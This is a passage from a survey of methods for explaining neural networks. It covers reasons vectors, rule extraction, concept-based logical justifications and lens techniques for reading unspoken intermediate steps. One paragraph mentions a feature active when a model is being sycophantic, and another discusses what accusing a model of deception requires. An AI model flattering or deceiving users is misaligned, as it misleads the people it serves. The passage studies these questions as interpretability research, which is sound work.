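Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, respond to Chalmers's challenge with a way of calculating how strongly a neuron (a single unit) supports a proposition. It works as follows:

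1. Choose a sample of inputs, such as labelled images. Hornischer and Leitgeb call these possible worlds, and treat a proposition as the set of worlds where it is true.
2. Run the network on each input and record the neuron's activation. The resulting list is the neuron's reasons vector.
3. Give each world a starting probability. Usually they are all equal.
4. Multiply each world's probability by e raised to the power of the neuron's activation there, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1.
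5. Compare the odds of the proposition before and after this update:

strength = ½ × ln(new odds ÷ old odds)

A neuron "speaks for" the proposition if its strength is positive and against it if its strength is negative. The ½ sets the scale so that a neuron with an activation of 1 wherever the proposition is true and −1 wherever it is false has a strength of 1.

Take a sample of four images:

| Image | Cat? | Indoors? | Activation | e to that power |
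|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | 2 | 7.39 |
| 2 | Yes | No | 1 | 2.72 |
| 3 | No | Yes | 0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | No | No | −1 | 0.37 |

The starting odds of a cat are 1 to 1. After the update, they are (7.39 + 2.72) to (1.00 + 0.37), or about 7.39 to 1. Half the natural logarithm of 7.39 is 1, so the neuron supports "this is a cat" with strength 1. It also supports "this is indoors" with strength 0.5. The method can therefore handle neurons with several meanings, and it handles groups of neurons by adding their vectors.

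The calculation uses only activations and labels, so it measures the information the neuron carries, and the result depends on the sample. If both cats had been indoors and both other images outdoors, "cat" and "indoors" would have been the same set of worlds and had the same strength, whatever the network did with the neuron. The underlying theory, in Leitgeb's *The Additive Logic of Epistemic Reasons*, is about normative reasons, which are facts that count in favour of a belief. A reasons vector is therefore closer to a justification than to a process explanation until someone intervenes on the neuron.

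Hornischer and Leitgeb intervened first on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. For images of a given digit, they took the 20 neurons in a late layer that counted most strongly against that digit and replaced each activation a with m − 3a, where m is the neuron's average activation, which pushes the neuron in the opposite direction. For every digit except 1, the network changed its answer every time. This was a fairly easy test, because any other digit counted as a success. When they tried to make the network give one particular wrong digit, they succeeded about 60% of the time for seven of the ten digits.

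Hornischer and Leitgeb then tested a small language model on sentences from film reviews. In the last layer, they reversed the five positions that most strongly supported a positive review and set the five that counted most strongly against it to their averages. This turned 97.9% of the model's correct "positive" answers into "negative", and a similar change in the other direction worked in 98.6% of cases. They had found the positions using a prompt that called for the word "positive" or "negative", but the test prompt called for the letter a or b, so the positions didn't merely favour one particular word. However, the last layer comes directly before the output, so changing it shows what helps determine the final answer but reveals little about how the model got there. They leave open how to turn the connections between neurons into a readable network of reasons, which reason logging would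 need.

They also trained the digit network three times from different random starting points, and different neurons ended up indicating the digit 3. Calculators of the same model share their wiring, so Lewis could interpret them all together. He allowed that human brains might differ too much for this, and that Karl would then have to be interpreted more or less alone. Trained networks also seem to differ too much to be interpreted together, even when they have the same design and training data.

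### Objections

One objection is that the evidence may never single out one interpretation. Davidson accepted this but didn't think it was a serious problem, because competing interpretations could describe the same pattern, as Fahrenheit and Celsius describe the same temperatures. That reply doesn't cover "cat" and "indoors", which make different predictions about a cat in a garden, so the remedy there is to test more images. Lewis doubted that two really different interpretations could both fit perfectly, and thought an apparent example would only show that a constraint was missing. If several interpretations tied for best, Lewis suggested accepting only what they agreed on. In a thought log, this might mean writing "small furry animal" when the tests can't separate cats from foxes.

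Some internal states may not correspond to any sentence. Chalmers gives the example of a mouse's map-like representation of places, and proposes broadening the notion of attitude to include maps and other structures that can be accurate or inaccurate. The grid-world agent may be an example. Before the agent reasoned, a probe identified its exact square only 34.8% of the time, but the probe's top prediction was at most one step away in 95.5% of cases. A spread of probabilities over nearby squares may describe the state better than "the agent is on this square", although the imprecision could also come from the probe. Other states may not represent anything. Claude 3 Sonnet had a feature that was active when the model was being sycophantic, but a system can flatter people without having the concept of flattery. A log that translated this feature as the goal "flatter the user" might include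 a reason the model didn't have.

A third dispute is over whether words like "belief" apply literally to these systems. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that language models meet key conditions of the main philosophical theories of representation. By contrast, *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues that what models write has no meaning because they can't have the right kind of intentions. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers avoids the dispute by speaking of quasi-beliefs, which a system has if its behaviour fits the interpretation that it believes something. Congdon (2025) notes in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that Chalmers admits this is only a new definition.

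The new definition does little harm when the aim is to recover a justification. Researchers can test whether a state carried the patient's age and affected the advice without deciding whether the model literally believed anything. But because quasi-beliefs depend on behaviour, finding one doesn't show which internal state, if any, corresponds to it. The choice of word also matters more for some accusations than for others. Deception, as Smolin and Wilder point out, means knowingly misleading someone, so accusing a model of it requires an account of what the model believed as well as evidence that its statement was false.

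## Symbolic rules and justifications fitted to a trained network

Researchers were turning trained networks into readable rules long before anyone proposed logging a network's reasoning. They mostly looked for rules that gave the same answers as the network, without trying to find out what it represented as true. Newer methods start from concepts that probes detect in the activations and use logic to derive the network's answer from them. Both kinds of result can look a lot like a trace from MYCIN, which showed the rules that the program had run. The network didn't run these rules, so there has to be some other reason to think that they describe it.

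### Rules from weights and rules from answers

In 1995, Robert Andrews, Joachim Diederich and Alan Tickle surveyed the existing methods and sorted them by how much of the network they use. **Decompositional** methods derive a rule for each unit from its weights, then combine these into rules for the whole network. **Pedagogical** methods ignore the weights and learn rules from the network's outputs. Some methods combine both approaches.

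A well-known decompositional method, from Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik (1993), produces M-of-N rules, which have the form "at least M of these N conditions are true". Take a unit with five inputs that are each 0 or 1, and count the unit as on if this sum is positive:

sum = 2.1A + 1.9B + 2.0C + 0.1D − 0.2E − 3

1. Group similar weights. A, B and C belong together, and so do D and E.
2. Replace each weight with its group's average, which is 2.0 for A, B and C and −0.05 for D and E.
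3. Drop any group that can't change the result. With one of A, B and C on, the sum is about −1, and with two on it is about 1. D and E can shift it by only 0.1, so they go.
4. Count how many of the remaining inputs it takes to overcome the −3. It takes two, so the rule is "on if at least 2 of A, B and C are on".

This rule matches the original unit on all 32 combinations of inputs. Ordinary if–then rules would need a separate rule for each pair of inputs, and expressing "at least 5 of 10" would require 252 rules.

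The same approach gives different rules for the two small networks from earlier, reflecting the difference in how they work. A pedagogical method would use only the four answers, which are the same for both networks.

TREPAN, which Mark Craven and Shavlik presented in 1995, is a pedagogical method that builds a decision tree, a series of questions ending in a classification. Ordinary tree-building programs run short of data after a few questions, because few examples fit all the answers so far. TREPAN gets around this by making up new inputs and running the network to label them:

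1. Find the branch where another question could help most. Its score is the share of inputs that reach it, multiplied by the share of those on which the tree and the network disagree.
2. If too few examples reach this branch, generate more that fit the answers so far and label them with the network.
3. Add the question that best separates the network's answers. It can be an M-of-N question.
4. Repeat until the tree reaches a size limit or further questions stop helping.

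If 30% of inputs reach a branch and the tree disagrees with the network on 10% of them, the branch scores 0.03. If 5% of inputs reach another branch and the tree disagrees with the network on 40% of them, that branch scores 0.02, so TREPAN would expand the first branch.

### What fidelity measures

Andrews and colleagues proposed four criteria for extracted rules: accuracy, fidelity, comprehensibility, and consistency, which is whether networks trained in different sessions yield rules that classify new cases alike. Accuracy compares the rules with the truth, while fidelity compares them with the network:

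fidelity = number of test inputs on which the rules and the network agree ÷ number of test inputs

Rules that correct the network's mistakes therefore gain accuracy and lose fidelity.

Fidelity depends on which inputs are in the test. Suppose the unit's weights had been less even:

sum = 3.2A + 1.6B + 1.2C − 3

The average weight is still 2.0, so carelessly putting all three in one group would again give the rule "at least 2 of A, B and C". But A alone now gives 0.2, and B and C together give −0.2, so the unit is on exactly when A is on, whatever the values of B and C. The rule is wrong for two of the eight combinations, so its fidelity is 75% if they are all equally common. If A and B have the same value in 98 of 100 test cases, however, its fidelity is at least 98%, though it would still wrongly give B as a reason in many of those cases.

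### NeuroLogic

Decompositional methods that work layer by layer usually can't handle more than very small networks, because the number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Geng, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *NEUROLOGIC*, avoid this by fitting rules to the activations at a single layer:

1. For each unit and each class, find the activation threshold that best separates the class from the others. The score is called purity, and it is the share of the class's inputs that reach the threshold plus the share of other inputs that don't. A useless unit scores 1 and a perfect one scores 2.
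2. Keep the units with the highest purity for each class. Each becomes a yes-or-no condition.
3. List the patterns of yes and no that occur for inputs in the class. The rule is that an input belongs to the class if it has any of these patterns.
4. Use a decision tree to shorten the rule.
5. Translate the conditions into terms that describe the input.

For example, suppose there are four conditions and every input in the class meets all of them, all but the third, or all but the fourth. These three patterns reduce to "the first two conditions are true, and so is at least one of the other two".

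Geng and colleagues compared their method with three others on small networks. C5.0, a standard decision-tree program, learns rules without using the network's layers, while ECLAIRE and CGXplain use them. The table gives average fidelity, with the average number of clauses (alternative sets of conditions) in brackets.

| Task | C5.0 | ECLAIRE | CGXplain | NeuroLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is exactly one of two inputs high? | 53.0% (1) | 91.4% (87) | 92.4% (3.6) | 90.3% (10.8) |
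| Hormone receptors in breast cancer | 89.3% (21.8) | 94.7% (48.3) | 94.7% (5.9) | 92.7% (5.8) |
| Type of breast tumour | 89.3% (12.8) | 89.4% (30) | 89.1% (5.2) | 92.0% (3.6) |
| Gamma rays or background particles | 85.4% (57.8) | 87.4% (392.2) | 91.5% (7.4) | 90.8% (6) |

The top row shows the task used for the small networks, with eight irrelevant inputs added. Neither relevant input predicts the answer by itself, so C5.0, which picks one input at a time, had no basis for choosing the first and did little better than guessing.

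The tumour results are less impressive than they look because only 8.7% of the patients had the rarer type. A rule that always predicted the common type would be right 91.3% of the time, which is more accurate than any of the four methods' rules. If the network predicts the rarer type about as often as it occurs, that rule would also have a fidelity of about 91%. A fidelity score therefore needs to be compared with that of the best rule that ignores the input.

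Geng and colleagues also applied NeuroLogic to DistilBERT, a transformer with six layers and about 66 million weights, which had been trained to sort tweets into anger, joy, optimism and sadness. The rules became more accurate with depth, from 38.92% at layer 1 to 80.58% at layer 6, compared with 80.59% for the model itself. These accuracies don't measure the rules' fidelity to the model, because the two could be wrong about different tweets. Each was wrong on about 19.4%, so they could in principle disagree on as many as 39%.

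The layer-6 rules have 114 clauses, with an average of four to six conditions each. A condition is met when a particular unit passes its threshold. To make the conditions readable, Geng and colleagues masked words in the tweets and noted which masked words made a clause fail. In the early layers, the main rule for sadness depended mostly on words such as "the", "I" and "of". By layer 6 it depended on "sad", "lost", "depression" and "nightmare".

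At identifying sad tweets, these words scored only 0.499 on F1, which combines the share of sad tweets a method finds with the share of its picks that are really sad, and has a maximum of 1. An existing dictionary of emotional words scored 0.297. So the rules are accurate when stated in terms of unnamed units, but putting them into words loses much of what the model does. The accurate version also comes from the last layer, where the model's answer is nearly determined.

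### Programs instead of rules

For tasks such as sorting a list, a program is a more natural description than a set of rules. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Dan Friedman, Alexander Wettig and Danqi Chen, 2023) restricts the design of small transformers so that each one can be converted into a Python program after training. Each part of the model reads named variables and writes its result to another, and attention must follow a definite matching rule. By design, the program does exactly what the trained model does, but the method doesn't work on ordinary transformers that are already trained.

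Eric Michaud and colleagues (2024) used ordinary training on recurrent networks, which read an input one piece at a time and carry a hidden state from each step to the next. Their system simplified each trained network, searched for discrete values in its hidden state, found formulas for how these values changed, and wrote the result as Python code. It solved 32 of 62 small algorithmic tasks. These tasks have short, exact solutions that a network can learn, but nobody has found a short program that writes like a chatbot.

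*Symbols and Neurons*, by Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, reviews 273 studies from 2017 to mid-2025 that combined symbols with deep networks. Only 79 were about extracting symbols from trained networks. Since 2020 this work has levelled off, while research on building symbols into the network has grown. The review also found that researchers evaluate their methods in very different ways and seldom test them with people.

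### Rudin's objection

In a 2019 article, Cynthia Rudin argued against explaining opaque models in high-stakes decisions with a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the original. Her argument is a reason to prefer building in the symbols. A surrogate that agreed with the original on every input could replace it, and any other surrogate misrepresents the original on some inputs. If a surrogate matches the original on 90% of inputs, someone who gets an explanation from it doesn't know whether their own case is in the other 10%.

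Rudin's main example was COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, in which the scores depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin objected that COMPAS itself might not depend on race in this way. If COMPAS used age in a way that the simple model couldn't match, the race term in that model might have compensated for the mismatch. Rudin recommended starting with models that people can read, and pointed out that a few short rules about age and past offences predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS.

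A surrogate can be exact and still much shorter than the original, as the rule "at least 2 of A, B and C" was. Rudin would say to use the rule and discard the unit, which is fair, but training a network may have been the only practical way to find the rule. Michaud and colleagues used networks to find rules like this.

Another reply is that anyone who can run both models can check whether they agree on a particular case and withhold the explanation if they don't. This handles the 10% of cases where the models disagree, but the explanations for the other 90% can still be wrong. In the example with uneven weights, the rule and the unit agree whenever A and B are both on, but the rule wrongly gives B as part of the reason. The COMPAS dispute involved the same problem, since a surrogate can predict a score well while using different information.

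Defenders of opaque models also say that readable ones are less accurate, which Rudin calls a myth. The evidence largely supports Rudin for tabular data such as criminal records. It is much weaker for language, where no readable model is nearly as accurate as a large transformer. Rudin's objection is therefore strong against giving a surrogate's reasons to a defendant, but researchers can still use a surrogate as a hypothesis about a network and then test it.

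### Justifications from recognised concepts

A justification only has to support the network's answer. Logic has an exact standard for this, called entailment. A set of statements entails a conclusion if the conclusion is true in every situation where all the statements are true.

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite, in *Aligning Artificial Neural Networks and Ontologies towards Explainable AI* (2021), applied this standard to pictures of toy trains. They trained three image classifiers on 25,000 pictures each. One recognised trains of Type A, one Type B and one Type C, all with about 99% accuracy. They also wrote an ontology, which is a set of concepts with axioms (basic statements) about how the concepts relate. In this ontology, a passenger car is a wagon with a circle inside and a freight wagon contains only other shapes. These axioms concern Type B:

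- A train is Type B if and only if it is a passenger train or a long freight train.
- A long freight train is a train that is both long and a freight train.
- A train with at least two freight wagons is a freight train.
- A train with at least two long wagons, or at least three wagons of any length, is a long train.
- A train with a long passenger car, or at least two passenger cars, is a passenger train.

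The classifiers had learned only from pictures and the labels for their own types, so they had never been given any of this.

To connect the ontology to the classifiers, de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite trained mapping networks, which are probes with one to three layers that each detect one concept from a classifier's activations. The probes needed only 800 labelled pictures for training and 200 for tuning. They initially read over 10,000 activations from the classifier's later layers, but on average 5% of these were enough. For "war train", one of the two kinds of Type A train, the probe needed only four activations, and accuracy rose from 97.2% to 99.3%.

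The probes generally worked best for concepts that the ontology connected to the classifier's task. None of the three classifiers yielded a good probe for open-roofed cars, which are irrelevant to all of the types. However, a probe could detect long trains in the Type C classifier, even though length isn't part of the definition of Type C. Most Type C trains in the data were long, and the classifier had apparently learned this.

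De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite also checked what the probes responded to by covering parts of the pictures with a grey square. The passenger-car probe's output fell when the square covered the passenger car. In 94% of 1,200 such tests, they could explain the probe's response by the concept's meaning.

Write φ for the classifier's output, such as "this train is Type B". A justification J is a set of axioms and observations from the probes that meets two conditions:

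J entails φ, and no smaller set within J entails φ

In the worked example, the classifier labels a picture as Type B. The axioms imply that the train must then be a passenger train or a long freight train, but not which. The probes detect a long train and a freight train, and don't detect a passenger train. The justification is:

1. This is a long train (observation).
2. This is a freight train (observation).
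3. A long freight train is a train that is both long and a freight train (axiom).
4. A train is Type B if it is a passenger train or a long freight train (axiom).

Statements 1 to 3 show that the train is a long freight train, and statement 4 makes it Type B. The conclusion doesn't follow if any of the four is removed. The justification leaves out the observation that the train isn't a passenger train because the proof doesn't need it. The classifier may still have used that observation, since a minimal proof can omit information that affected the classification.

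De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite looked for such justifications for 1,000 pictures per classifier, all showing trains of the right type. A picture can have several minimal justifications. They counted each justification as correct if it used only correctly detected concepts.

| Justifications found for a picture | Type A | Type B | Type C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 85.5% | 94.2% | 90.6% |
| Some correct | 14.3% | 2.1% | 8.9% |
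| None correct | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| No justification found | 0.0% | 3.0% | 0.4% |

"Correct" here means that the observations are true of the picture. The axioms are true by definition in this small world, so a correct justification is a sound argument that the train is Type B. These percentages don't measure whether the classifier followed that argument. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite concede that the justifications don't necessarily represent how the networks reach their outputs, and compare them to the reasons people come up with when asked to explain a choice they have already made.

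The restriction to trains of the right type also matters, because true observations and true axioms can't entail a wrong label. If the classifier had wrongly labelled a picture as Type B, the method would have found no justification or built one on a false observation. In an uncontrolled setting, a missing justification could therefore be a useful warning, although a poor choice of concepts could also cause one.

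### What a second ontology would yield

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite compare ontologies to coordinate systems. A person can explain the same geometric fact in Cartesian or polar coordinates. The explanations will differ, and probably neither will literally match how the person understands the fact, but both can be meaningful.

Suppose the ontology contained only concepts about wagons, and the train in the example had three wagons, two of them carrying freight. The justification could then be that the train has at least three wagons, that at least two of them are freight wagons, and that any such train is Type B. This justification is also minimal and entails the output. The same output from the same classifier can therefore have different justifications depending on the ontology, and entailment provides no way to choose between them.

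The group later tried something close to this. Ferreira, de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Looking Inside the Black-Box*, no longer gave the system an ontology. Instead, a program searched for rules that connected the concepts the probes detected to the classifier's answers. *Logic Based Explanations for Neural Networks* (Leite, de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) reports that the rules agreed with the three classifiers on 98.8% to 99.8% of pictures when the vocabulary described whole trains, and on 94.6% to 98.2% when it described wagons.

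The two rules classify some trains differently. In the train vocabulary, Type B trains are passenger trains and long freight trains. In the wagon vocabulary, they are trains that have a long passenger car, or at least three wagons including two freight wagons. A train with only two short passenger cars is Type B by the first definition but not by the second, so at least one rule is wrong about how the classifier would label it, and the rules' high fidelity doesn't show which.

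Fidelity depends on the vocabulary, though. With 20 random sets of five concepts, average fidelity fell to 72.6%. For one set, the best rule the program could find for Type A was that every train is Type A, which agreed with the classifier half the time. Two different vocabularies can also both be right, because a network might detect wagons in one layer and combine them into kinds of train in a later one.

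Another experiment by the group gives better evidence that the activations add information. They put four traffic signals in each picture, two at the top and two at the bottom, and trained 50 networks to tell whether any signal was on. Whenever a top signal was on, a bottom one was too, so a network could solve the task using either pair. When the group fitted rules to the dataset's own labels, they always got the rule about the bottom signals. When they used concepts detected in each network's activations, the rule was about the top signals for 22% of the networks, the bottom signals for 42%, and some other combination for 36%.

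The labels are the same for every network, so they couldn't have revealed such differences. One could easily confirm the rules by showing each network a picture with only a top signal on.

In *Looking Inside the Black-Box*, a student review of the 2022 work, Fulde (2023) points out that toy trains are an easy case because their features are nearly all-or-nothing and the probes are unusually accurate. The quality of the rules depended heavily on probe accuracy, with a correlation of about 0.82. For a network that recognises thousands of things, experts would also need to choose and label an enormous number of concepts.

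Choosing the concepts is easier with a large existing vocabulary. In *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2026) label the units of an image classifier from a hierarchy of about 2 million classes drawn from Wikipedia. They use logical deduction to find a class that fits the pictures that activate a unit. They warn that researchers often check only whether a unit labelled "sky" responds to sky. The unit may also respond to rivers and skyscrapers, which would make its activity poor evidence of sky. They therefore attach an error margin to each label. A justification built on detected concepts needs these margins because it is no more reliable than the detections it relies on.

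### Changing a concept

In 2025, de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite, in *On Modifying the Perception of a Neural Network*, wrote that the rules from 2022 mostly capture correlations and so can't predict what would happen if a concept were different. They developed an intervention to find out:

1. Collect 200 pictures with a concept and 200 without it.
2. Find the units whose activations overlap least between the two sets.
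3. Set each of these units to its median value for pictures with the concept, to make the network respond as if the concept were present. To remove the concept, use the median for pictures without it.

They tried this on the Type A classifier. In the ontology, war trains and empty trains are Type A, and a train with both a reinforced car and a passenger car is a war train. A train with a passenger car and no reinforced car is therefore not Type A, but the classifier should label it Type A if it is made to detect a reinforced car. The table shows how often the classifier's answer changed when the ontology implied it should.

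| Concept | Units changed | Concept added | Concept removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty train | 14 | 99.6% | 100.0% |
| Passenger car | 21 | 92.8% | 91.0% |
| Reinforced car | 18 | 99.8% | 92.0% |
| War train | 11 | 97.6% | 100.0% |

When the ontology implied no change, the answer stayed the same at least 98.4% of the time. It is striking that changing so few of the classifier's roughly 2 million units had such specific effects. The results for the two kinds of car are more informative than those for "war train" and "empty train", which are the two halves of the definition of Type A. Changing either half is close to changing the answer directly.

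The lower figures for passenger cars led De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite to test how the classifier relates passenger cars to empty trains, which by definition have none. When they added "empty train" to 1,000 trains with passenger cars, a probe no longer detected a passenger car in 95.6% of cases. When they added "passenger car" to 1,000 empty trains, the output of the "empty train" probe changed in only 2% of cases. The two inferences are equally valid in the ontology, but the classifier seems to have learned only the first. A justification that inferred "it isn't empty" from "it has a passenger car" would be logically valid but would describe a step this classifier doesn't seem to take.

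The intervention can also locate mistakes. When the classifier failed to recognise a Type A train and a probe showed that it had missed a reinforced car, adding that concept corrected the answer in 96.1% of cases. For missed passenger cars, the figure was 98.7%. The missing concept very likely caused these errors, a conclusion that entailment alone could not establish.

The method also worked on photographs, though less well. A standard image classifier recognised 70% of pictures of Rhodesian ridgebacks, a dog breed, but 36% when the dogs' faces were covered. Setting 109 units to the values typical of a visible face raised this to 64%. On German road signs, adding or removing a black symbol or a black band produced the expected answer in 91.4% to 100% of cases.

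### Proofs that certain inputs are enough

Logic can also provide guarantees about the network itself. A formal abductive explanation is a minimal set of input features that is enough to fix the answer, whatever the other features are. Paul, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Explanations for Neuro-Symbolic AI*, define it as follows. If the network κ gives the answer c for an input v, the explanation is a smallest-possible set of features X (no feature can be dropped) such that:

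for every input x, if x matches v on all the features in X, then κ(x) = c

One of their examples is a system that reads two handwritten binary numbers, 000 and 101, and answers that the first is not greater than the second. The leading digits are enough to explain this, because a three-digit binary number that starts with 0 is at most 3 and one that starts with 1 is at least 4. The explanation also identifies the pixels that are enough to make the network read those two digits as 0 and 1. In this system, a written rule compares the digits after the network reads them, whereas the train classifiers contained no such rule.

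The proof is about the network itself, not a surrogate, so there is no fidelity gap. But it covers only which inputs give which answers. For both small networks, it explains that inputs of 1 and 1 give 0 because both inputs are needed, since changing either would change the answer. The proof is correct for both networks but does not distinguish between them.

Such proofs also take a lot of computation, especially for large networks. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation by calculating limits on each unit's possible values and using them to simplify the problem. Paul and colleagues instead require the guarantee only for inputs within a certain distance of the original. That makes the proof easier to find, but a feature left out of the justification might still change the network's answer for a picture beyond that distance.

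## Finding the intermediate steps of a solution in hidden states

A set of statements can entail a network's answer even if nothing inside the network corresponds to the steps from those statements to the answer. A more demanding test starts from a correct solution and looks for its intermediate results in the network's activations. For example, a person working out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 gets 21, then 42, then 49. These steps are recoverable if someone can read 21 and then 42 from the activations as the network computes 49, even if the network doesn't write them down. As with probes, finding a step doesn't prove that the network used it.

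A researcher could use a probe to look for 21, but would have to choose that number in advance and train the probe on labelled examples. Vocabulary projection does not require either step.

### Reading an activation as a list of words

Vocabulary projection takes the multiplication that turns the final residual stream into token scores, applies it to an activation from an earlier point and ranks the tokens by score. The blogger nostalgebraist described this in 2020 as the logit lens ("logit" is the technical name for a raw score):

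scores = W × norm(h)

Here h is the activation, norm is a rescaling step, and W is a table with one row of numbers for each token. The result is the ranking of tokens the model would produce if the remaining layers added nothing.

The logit lens works well near the end of a network. In earlier layers, the same concept can have different coordinates, and the top tokens are often meaningless. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, gives an example from a small open model with 34 layers. The prompt was "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In the middle layers, the lens mostly gave possible next words such as "been" and "not". "Spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26, shortly before "eight" at layer 29.

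### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper from Anthropic, correct for the change of coordinates. A Jacobian is a table of how much each number in an output changes when each number in the input changes slightly. The method has four steps:

1. Run the model on 1,000 passages of text.
2. At each position in a passage, calculate how a tiny change to one layer's activation would change the final layer's activation, both at that position and at every later one.
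3. Average all these tables to get a single table J for that layer.
4. To read an activation, multiply it by J and then apply vocabulary projection.

In symbols, with t for the position of the change and t′ for the position of its effect:

J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), over all passages and all t′ ≥ t

scores = W × norm(J × h)

Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and the rows of W for "spider" and "eight" are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The logit lens reads an activation of (0, 2) as "eight", with a score of 2 against 0 for "spider" (ignoring rescaling). But if the remaining layers usually swap the two numbers, J turns (0, 2) into (2, 0), and the correct reading is "spider". If J changed nothing, the two lenses would be identical.

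In a question about legs, a slight push towards "spider" also makes "eight" more likely. Averaging over many unrelated passages largely cancels out such effects, leaving the general tendency of an activation to make the model say a particular word, now or later. An older method, the tuned lens, also fits a table for each layer, but trains it to predict the model's final output. Gurnee and colleagues found that it tended to produce the final answer early and miss the steps in between.

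*J-Space* reports that on the web-spinning prompt, the Jacobian lens gave "spiders" at layer 21 and ranked it first from layers 22 to 24, followed by "legs" and "claws" in later layers. This is only one prompt, but the Jacobian lens showed the intermediate concept several layers earlier than the logit lens did.

Gurnee and colleagues worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a large commercial model. The lens gave mostly noise in the first third of the model's layers and the next word of the output in the last few. In the layers between, it often gave words that were in neither the prompt nor the output. When they told the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting, the lens gave "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven".

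The researchers gave a related model, Claude Opus 4.5, the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The intermediate results, 21 and 42, and the answer, 49, at first rose through the rankings together. Then 21 reached the top about 71% of the way through the network, 42 at about 79%, and 49 only in the final layers. The steps of this solution could therefore be recovered in the right order.

### Exchanging one unspoken word for another

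The right order suggests that the model calculated 42 from 21, but doesn't prove it. To test whether the words affect the answer, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged them. In each layer, the lens associates every token with a vector, a list of numbers as long as the activation. If an activation contains an amount a of the "spider" vector and an amount b of the "ant" vector, the exchange is:

new activation = h + (b − a) × spider + (a − b) × ant

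If the original activation contains 3 of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", the new one contains 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant", and everything else stays the same. This method is related to the interchange intervention, in which researchers replace part of an activation with its value from a run on another input.

The model normally completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8, but after the exchange it gave 6. In another test, the model was completing a rhyming couplet, and the lens gave "fight" at the start of the second line. After Gurnee and colleagues exchanged "fight" for "light", the line ended in "morning light" instead of "coming fight". The word before the rhyme also changed, so the model had been choosing that word to fit an ending it hadn't yet written.

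Across 50 questions that required an unstated intermediate fact, the exchange produced the answer that matched the new word 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Gurnee and colleagues found that exchanging the vectors for intermediate words, such as "spider", took effect earlier in the network than exchanging the vectors for answers, such as "8", by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. This is evidence that the intermediate exchanges didn't work merely because the vectors overlap. If overlap were the explanation, exchanging animals would work by exchanging some of the answer, so exchanging the answers directly should work at the same depth.

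Anthropic published three invited reviews alongside the paper, as Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). One is by Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind. He repeated the core experiments on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, and accepts the main result. But he reports that for some prompts, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate word, so the less interesting explanation may be right in some cases.

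Gurnee and colleagues also built vectors for intermediate concepts without the lens, by averaging activations from prompts that implied the same concept. They split each vector into a combination of a few lens vectors, which typically accounted for 10–15% of its variance, and a remainder. Swapping the lens part changed the answer in 61% of 90 questions, compared with 28% for the remainder. The remainder's effect fell to 6% when they stopped the concept from re-entering the lens vectors in later layers.

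The exchanges were less reliable when one vector had to work for many different questions. Replacing France with China should change the answers about the capital, the language and the continent, and in this example it did. Over 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, the expected answer ranked first in 76, or 101 at double strength. The exchanges worked best for countries and worst for number words, possibly because the model does simple arithmetic somewhere the lens doesn't reach, or because its representations of small numbers don't match the vectors for the corresponding words. For the (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 problem, however, separate interventions confirmed that the intermediate results mattered at the depths where the lens found them.

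### What breaks when the words are removed

Gurnee and colleagues next deleted the ten most active lens vectors from the activation at every token, over a range of layers. They kept the vectors for words that the model was about to output, so that any damage would come from losing unspoken words.

When they did this over the widest range of layers, accuracy on the questions with an unstated intermediate fact fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Performance also fell on Caesar ciphers, analogies, summaries, trivia questions, translation and sonnets, where Sonnet 4.5 did worse than an undamaged Haiku 4.5. But the model could still answer multiple-choice questions, find answers in a passage, classify sentiment and judge whether a sentence was grammatical.

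On mathematical word problems, the removal did much less damage when the model wrote out its working than when it had to answer immediately. This fits the idea that the unspoken words hold intermediate results, since a model that writes these results down has less need to hold them internally.

The lens vectors make up only a small part of an activation. About 25 were typically active at once, and together they never explained more than 10% of the activation's variance beyond what random vectors would. But the exchanges showed that variance doesn't measure information or importance.

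Two other experiments show that a list of recovered words can mislead in both directions. In the first, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the lens gave "Spanish" whatever the task was, although the word affected only some of the tasks. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "Spanish" with "French", the model named the language as French and gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could still detect an inserted French sentence.

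The second experiment showed that a model can use a quantity that does not appear in the lens. The text had lines of roughly equal length, so the model had to keep track of how many characters were in a line to continue it. It broke its lines in about the right place, yet no numbers appeared in the lens. When asked how long the line was, the model answered 46, and numbers appeared at 20 positions. Exchanging the forties for the sixties changed this answer to 65 but did not affect where the model broke lines.

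Gurnee and colleagues can't predict which tasks will depend on these words. This makes it harder to recover reasons with the lens, because an empty readout could mean that the model either didn't use a step or used it in another form.

### What the reviewers questioned

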